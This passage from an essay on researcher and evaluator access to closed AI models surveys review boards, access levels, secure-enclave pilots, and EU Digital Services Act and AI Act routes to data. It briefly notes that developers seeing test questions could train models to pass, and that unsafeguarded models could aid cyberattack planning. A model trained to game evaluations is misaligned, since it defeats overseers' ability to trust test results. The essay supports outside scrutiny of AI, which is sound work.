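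In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board for researcher access. Researchers would submit their goals, the access they need and an ethics statement, and a board drawn from universities, industry, civil society and affected groups would recommend which proposals to accept. The developer could still approve, reject or defer each one. If the board published its recommendations, it would at least be awkward for a company to keep rejecting proposals from its critics.

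A public body could select researchers instead. The US National Science Foundation already does so through the NAIRR pilot, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) knows how to evaluate models and is familiar with many developers. But NAIRR serves only researchers in the United States, and the British institute struggled to get access for itself.

In the third version, proposed by Longpre and colleagues, several trusted organizations give API keys to their own researchers. This spreads decisions about access more widely than a single board would, so a critic rejected by one organization could apply to another.

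In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) make the more modest proposal that each company publish which groups may receive which kinds of access, and under what conditions it would grant or withdraw that access. The company would keep control, but a rejected applicant could compare the decision with the published rules. Kembery and Reed call developers' access decisions "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation", and note that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining who those parties were.

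All of these arrangements can improve how researchers are selected, but none would allow an outsider to overrule a developer that refuses access. Harrington and Vermeulen conclude that legislation may be necessary.

### Secrets, theft and liability

Developers have serious reasons for caution. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot get the weights back. Lesser forms of access also carry risks. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

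The usual reply is that outsiders can run their code on the developer's servers while the weights stay there. Casper and colleagues show that a simple ban on sharing weights would be a poor rule, because a small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief much, while the products of weights and activations might be enough to reconstruct the model. A developer therefore has to examine what each request would reveal, which takes skilled staff and time.

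Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means, because an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Casper and colleagues answer that financial auditors handle the same problem with confidentiality contracts and rules on independence. They add that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. The comparison is fair, but they concede that companies may find it harder to enforce the rules on outside auditors than on their own staff.

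The query system protects privacy well, as long as someone checks that the results do not identify individuals. It does much less to reduce legal risk. OpenAI, Google and Midjourney have all faced legal claims that they obtained training data in breach of copyright, and illegal images in a dataset could make a developer criminally liable. Hiding the raw data from the auditor does not help here, because the company is worried about what the audit might find. Harrington and Vermeulen consider it unlikely that closed developers will release their training data. As a fallback, they suggest that developers list the main datasets they used, describe the other sources, and explain how they processed them. But this documentation would not have revealed the abuse images in LAION-5B if the developer had not noticed them.

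Charnock and colleagues judge that safeguards used in other industries can probably control the security risks. They argue largely by analogy, and they acknowledge that some tools for private computation must become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale.

### Access levels and pilots since 2024

Charnock and colleagues also propose a common scale of three access levels for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. They link these levels to the "appropriate" access mentioned in the EU's code of practice.

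| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting before release, including versions with fewer safeguards; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, some training topics, safeguards and their performance, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, output probabilities, sampling settings and filter responses | Adds internal test methods and details of the model's tools and settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
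| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Major advances where release depends on the results |

Even AL1 requires much more than an ordinary API account, and outside evaluators have received less than it requires. In 2025, they had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the January 2026 paper, AL2 is within companies' reach, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already given British and American government testers some of what it requires, such as details of their filters. AL3 was still hypothetical, according to the same paper, because outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. If so, the National Deep Inference Facility had not provided it either. David Bau proposed this US facility in 2023 to give researchers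 the hardware and software for query-based audits of foundation models.

Remote audits have made more progress. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes one at the video platform Dailymotion. The company uploaded data linking each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video, and gave outside researchers mock data for developing their code. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* demonstrates the same approach on a language model's private training data. The evaluator analyzed the data without being able to read it directly.

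Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass. One solution is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose hardware can prove which software it is running. Both sides approve the code, send in their encrypted material and receive only the agreed results. This also reduces the need to trust the developer to run the right program.

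OpenMined tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the public model GPT-2 stood in for a secret one and that the test set had five rows. The process took about 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The pilot showed that two organizations could follow the procedure, but it involved no real secrets.

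OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2026 pilot in which AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses. Google DeepMind (2026) published its own account in August. The evaluators still only sent prompts and collected responses, so the pilot made black-box testing more trustworthy but did not extend it to the model's internals. The classifier test for sycophancy would require an enclave that also lets approved code read the activations.

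### Who gets the strongest models

Some outsiders had trouble getting even black-box access to the most capable models of 2026. When Anthropic judged Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body allowed to assess its safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Within a week, the institute warned that the model could hack into critical infrastructure previously considered secure. In late June, the forum post *Model access for third-parties* said that the public could not buy access to the strongest internal models at any price, and that almost none of the outside safety groups it listed had access either.

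General release only partly solved the problem because the public versions had stricter safeguards. Several safety researchers complained about refusals in comments on the post, whose author had not seen such complaints before. One said that cybersecurity filters had become a "huge issue" for their work on controlling AI systems. Another reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behavior, could use Anthropic's Fable only with the model's filters on AI research in place. METR, another evaluator, had said publicly that OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before release. OpenAI and Anthropic run programs that give vetted organizations fuller access for cybersecurity work, but one commenter knew of no equivalent for research on AI itself.

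Outsiders cannot always find out who has what access. A METR employee wrote that, as far as they knew, the organization had made no public statement about its current access, and a commenter suggested that disclosure might bring companies many similar requests for access. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

A developer that gave access to earlier models may still withhold the next one. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. The decision caused concern within the British government, whose institute had relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

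## Access required by law: the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

Harrington and Vermeulen discuss legislation only at the end of their eighth recommendation. They write that "it may be necessary to legally mandate external structured access", both for AI safety institutes and for authorized outside researchers, because developers had been reluctant to let even the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models. They offer Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) as a model, but do not specify which developers a mandate would bind or what the penalties would be. They leave the levels of access and the rules on confidentiality and publication to a future consultation. They suggest that existing bodies, such as the European Commission's AI Office or the US National Science Foundation, could run the scheme.

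The British institute had difficulty getting access partly because companies reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries. They also wanted to know how it ran its tests, how long these would take and how it would report back. A statute could settle such questions by fixing a procedure. In July 2024 the British government indicated that it might make safety requirements mandatory, but testing still depended on the company's consent when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026.

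### How Article 40(4) works

The DSA imposes its strictest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights and minors. Under Article 40(4), outside researchers can obtain non-public data to study those risks and judge the company's countermeasures. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the article, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the access procedure, which opened in late October 2025.

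The decision belongs to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, of the country where the company has its EU base. A request goes through up to six steps:

1. **Application.** The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the deciding coordinator or to the one in their own country. The latter makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.
2. **Vetting.** The deciding coordinator checks that the researchers belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The coordinator has 80 working days, and can take longer if it gives reasons.
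3. **Reasoned request.** If the application succeeds, the coordinator tells the company which data to provide, by what date and by what means.
4. **Amendment.** The company has 15 days to ask for changes on one of two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the purpose. The coordinator decides within 15 days.
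5. **Mediation.** A company that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, which it pays for. The coordinator may decline. Otherwise the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and at most 40 more to finish. If they fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands.
6. **Delivery.** The company sends the data through a suitable interface, or the researchers analyze it in a secure processing environment that the data never leaves.

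The two grounds in step 4 only allow the company to ask for an amendment, and the coordinator decides whether to grant it. Harrington and Vermeulen mistakenly describe them as grounds for rejecting a proposal. Under the delegated regulation, commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse access, though they can justify stricter security. The coordinator has to weigh how likely and severe the alleged harm is, and whether the chosen safeguards already reduce it. A company can still go to court. According to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal against the reasoned request within tight time limits.

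This procedure addresses the gatekeeper criticism better than the voluntary review boards do, because a company cannot turn down a researcher whose project it dislikes. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that the research must concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can live anywhere. Harrington and Vermeulen hoped that an independent advisory body would judge the scientific merit of applications, but the delegated regulation only allows coordinators to consult independent experts case by case.

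### The first applications

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were on a three-person team from two Dutch universities that applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok may have boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for some public posts that were hard to collect and non-public material such as reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application on February 19, 2026.

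*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) recounts that the team had failed five of the seven conditions. Their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority, so they had not proved that they worked at their universities. The authority also wanted more information about their commercial independence, their security measures, the need for the data and time frames, and what they would publish. The team had assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply because they had submitted their application through the Dutch coordinator, but that coordinator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

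Two members of this team had taken part in a pilot on data access, so inexperience is a poor explanation. They had applied before the coordinators issued much of their guidance, and they admit they were partly testing the system. They now advise researchers to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Goanta and Iamnitchi still defend the high burden of proof because the data can be so sensitive. A small nonprofit without such staff would find that burden much harder to meet.

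By May 19, 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and some dealt with AI features. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarizes a talk in Hamburg on September 16, 2026, by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. She reported that the coordinators reviewed applications closely, often over several rounds, and still had not approved any.

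One pending application concerns generative AI. In the week the procedure opened, the Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. The group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the summary, because news organizations depend on those visits for income. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the application went to the German coordinator.

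Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote on September 4 that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access to investigate AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch had announced only that it was requesting the data, and if Weller was right, nobody had received any under Article 40(4) by mid-September. AlgorithmWatch had therefore almost certainly applied for the data but not received it. Its application will also test whether a group that campaigns as well as investigates counts as a research organization.

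AlgorithmWatch had made an earlier request with the nonprofit AI Forensics. On February 17, 2024, when Article 40(4) was supposed to take effect, they asked Microsoft for data that included public use of its Copilot chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. They wanted to study chatbots before the European Parliament elections that June. The detailed rules came 20 months after the request, long after the elections.

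### Data that is already public

Article 40(12) gives researchers a separate, simpler route to data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. They apply directly to the company and do not need to belong to a research organization, so researchers at nonprofits can also apply. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. The company must respond without undue delay and, where technically possible, provide the data in real time.

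Because the company handles these applications itself, it can obstruct them, as X did. The Commission found that X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set quotas too low and forbidden researchers to collect public data independently. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, €40 million of the fine was for these failings. Researchers also won in court in February 2026, when the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to share data on the reach of posts about Hungary's parliamentary election, with immediate effect, as Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) reports. These cases show that the DSA can force an unwilling company to share data, though so far only public data.

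The right to publicly accessible data may give researchers little information about a chatbot. Millions of people can see a post on X, whereas ChatGPT writes each answer for one person. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but companies already dispute what counts as public on social media, where public and private are easier to tell apart.

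### How the law reached ChatGPT

The DSA has no category for AI models. In February 2024 Laureline Lemoine and Mathias Vermeulen, who coauthored the Mozilla report, examined when generative AI products would fall within its scope. The Mozilla report builds on that work and describes one way a model becomes subject to Article 40, which is when a very large platform or search engine includes it as a feature. That could cover products from Microsoft, Google and Meta, such as Google's AI Overviews.

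The other route is to treat the chatbot as a search engine. Under the DSA, a service counts as a search engine if it lets people search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine recall arguing in 2023 that ChatGPT would meet this definition once it had access to the web. OpenAI later built search into ChatGPT and, from 2024, accepted in its transparency reports that the general duties for search engines applied.

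On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Its search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, so the additional duties apply from January 2027. These duties include risk assessments, independent audits and data access under Article 40.

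### A request to OpenAI

Suppose a political scientist at a German university wants to know which news sources ChatGPT recommends to people who ask about a national election. She can type in questions herself and record the sources, but she can't see what other people ask or which links they open. From January 2027 she could request three kinds of data for the eight weeks before the vote:

- how often ChatGPT's search function cited each website in answers about the election, and how often users followed the link
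- the results of experiments in which OpenAI showed links differently to different groups of users
- a log of changes to the rules for selecting or blocking sources

All three resemble examples in the delegated regulation, which mentions data on engagement, content recommendations, tests of new features and changes to moderation systems. The risks listed in the DSA include those to elections and media pluralism. She would also avoid most of the privacy problem by asking for totals instead of conversations. If she needed the users' questions, she would have to give a legal basis for processing personal data and would probably have to work in a secure environment.

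OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so the Irish coordinator would presumably decide on the application. OpenAI might object that the website totals reveal how its ranking works. It would then have to offer an alternative, such as totals for groups of similar websites, and the coordinator would decide whether that was good enough for the study. If every step, including mediation, took the maximum time allowed, the process would last about 33 weeks, not counting public holidays, extensions or a lawsuit.

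Researchers would have a weaker legal claim to data on ordinary chats. Much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the designation does not appear to separate its functions. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. They also argue that the chat function could be covered indirectly, since OpenAI must assess risks from the "related systems" of its search engine. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a request to study how ChatGPT responds to lonely teenagers, for example, could fail because the conversations involved no search.

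It is even less certain that a researcher could study the model itself. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by limiting the term to predefined, anonymized statistics. The delegated regulation's examples are broader, and the Commission expects them to evolve, but they do not include a model's weights or activations. Article 40(3) of the DSA requires companies to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, but only to the Commission and the deciding coordinator.

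Article 40(4) also does not clearly entitle anyone to run an experiment. Under the delegated regulation, a request for data may be amended because the data do not exist. A researcher who wanted OpenAI to run new prompts through a version of its model without safeguards would be asking for results that do not yet exist. Article 40(4) is a useful template for choosing researchers and handling objections, but a law on access to AI models would therefore have to define separately what researchers may do with them.

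### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly. Harrington and Vermeulen cite some of its provisions by their draft numbers, which changed in the final text. The documentation duty moved from Article 52c.1(a) to Article 53(1)(a), the public summary of training content from Article 52c.1(d) to Article 53(1)(d), and the Commission's power to adjust the criteria for the riskiest models from Article 52a.3 to Article 51(3).

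Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, with exceptions for some open models. The AI Office can demand this documentation, but the public cannot. Developers must also publish a reasonably detailed summary of the training content. Under the Commission's 2025 template, the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites but does not include the data itself. Article 55 also requires developers of models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce their risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of compute.

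Harrington and Vermeulen welcomed the public summary as a possible starting point but found the Act insufficient for outside research. It requires developers to test their models but sets no minimum conditions for outside scrutiny. It also gives independent researchers no right of access, so a company could comply with Article 55 and still refuse every university that asked to study its model.

The AI Office's own powers go much further. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to establish compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers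 took effect on August 2, 2026. An academic could use them only as an expert working for the Commission, on a question the Commission had chosen.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, involves more outsiders. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere signed it, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

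Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test such a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. This is considerably more access than an ordinary API account provides. The developer still chooses the evaluators but must publish its criteria. These terms do not oblige Anthropic to choose the British institute, so Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 could be consistent with the code if other qualified evaluators tested the model.

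The code also contains a safe harbor, in which signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The ban on technical retaliation should cover account suspensions, which HackerOne's standard text for companies does not mention. But the safe harbor is for evaluators of systemic risk. The code's required list of such risks is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so an artist who tests an image generator for copying could hardly rely on the safe harbor.

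The 2026 amendments to the AI Act came from a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. The proposal mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and kept the model duties in Articles 53 and 55. It would also have had the AI Office supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, which could more closely align oversight of a product like ChatGPT under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. It did not include a right of access for researchers.

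### Who can see what

| Route | Who gets access | To what | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research organizations | Non-public data held by very large platforms and search engines | The national coordinator where the company has its EU base |
| DSA, Article 40(12) | Independent researchers, including those at nonprofits | Publicly accessible data on the same services | The company at first; the Commission can enforce |
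| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office and experts appointed for the task | General-purpose models, including source code | The Commission |
| Code of Practice | Qualified external evaluators | Models with systemic risk, including versions with fewer safeguards | The developer, by published criteria |

The two laws also use different criteria to select companies. The DSA's criterion is the number of users, so Article 40 does not cover a very capable model with a small European audience. ChatGPT was the only chatbot among the three services the Commission designated in August 2026. The AI Act's criterion is mainly the computing power used in training, which indicates a model's capabilities better than user numbers do but is a poor measure of its influence on the public.

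A university researcher who wants to test whether a closed model's activations encode a user's politics has no clear right to do so under either law. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act might give her records of how ChatGPT's search function treated its users. Under the AI Act, the AI Office could demand deeper access to the model, but she could take part only if the Commission appointed her. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would have to select her, and the code does not guarantee selected researchers access to the activations.
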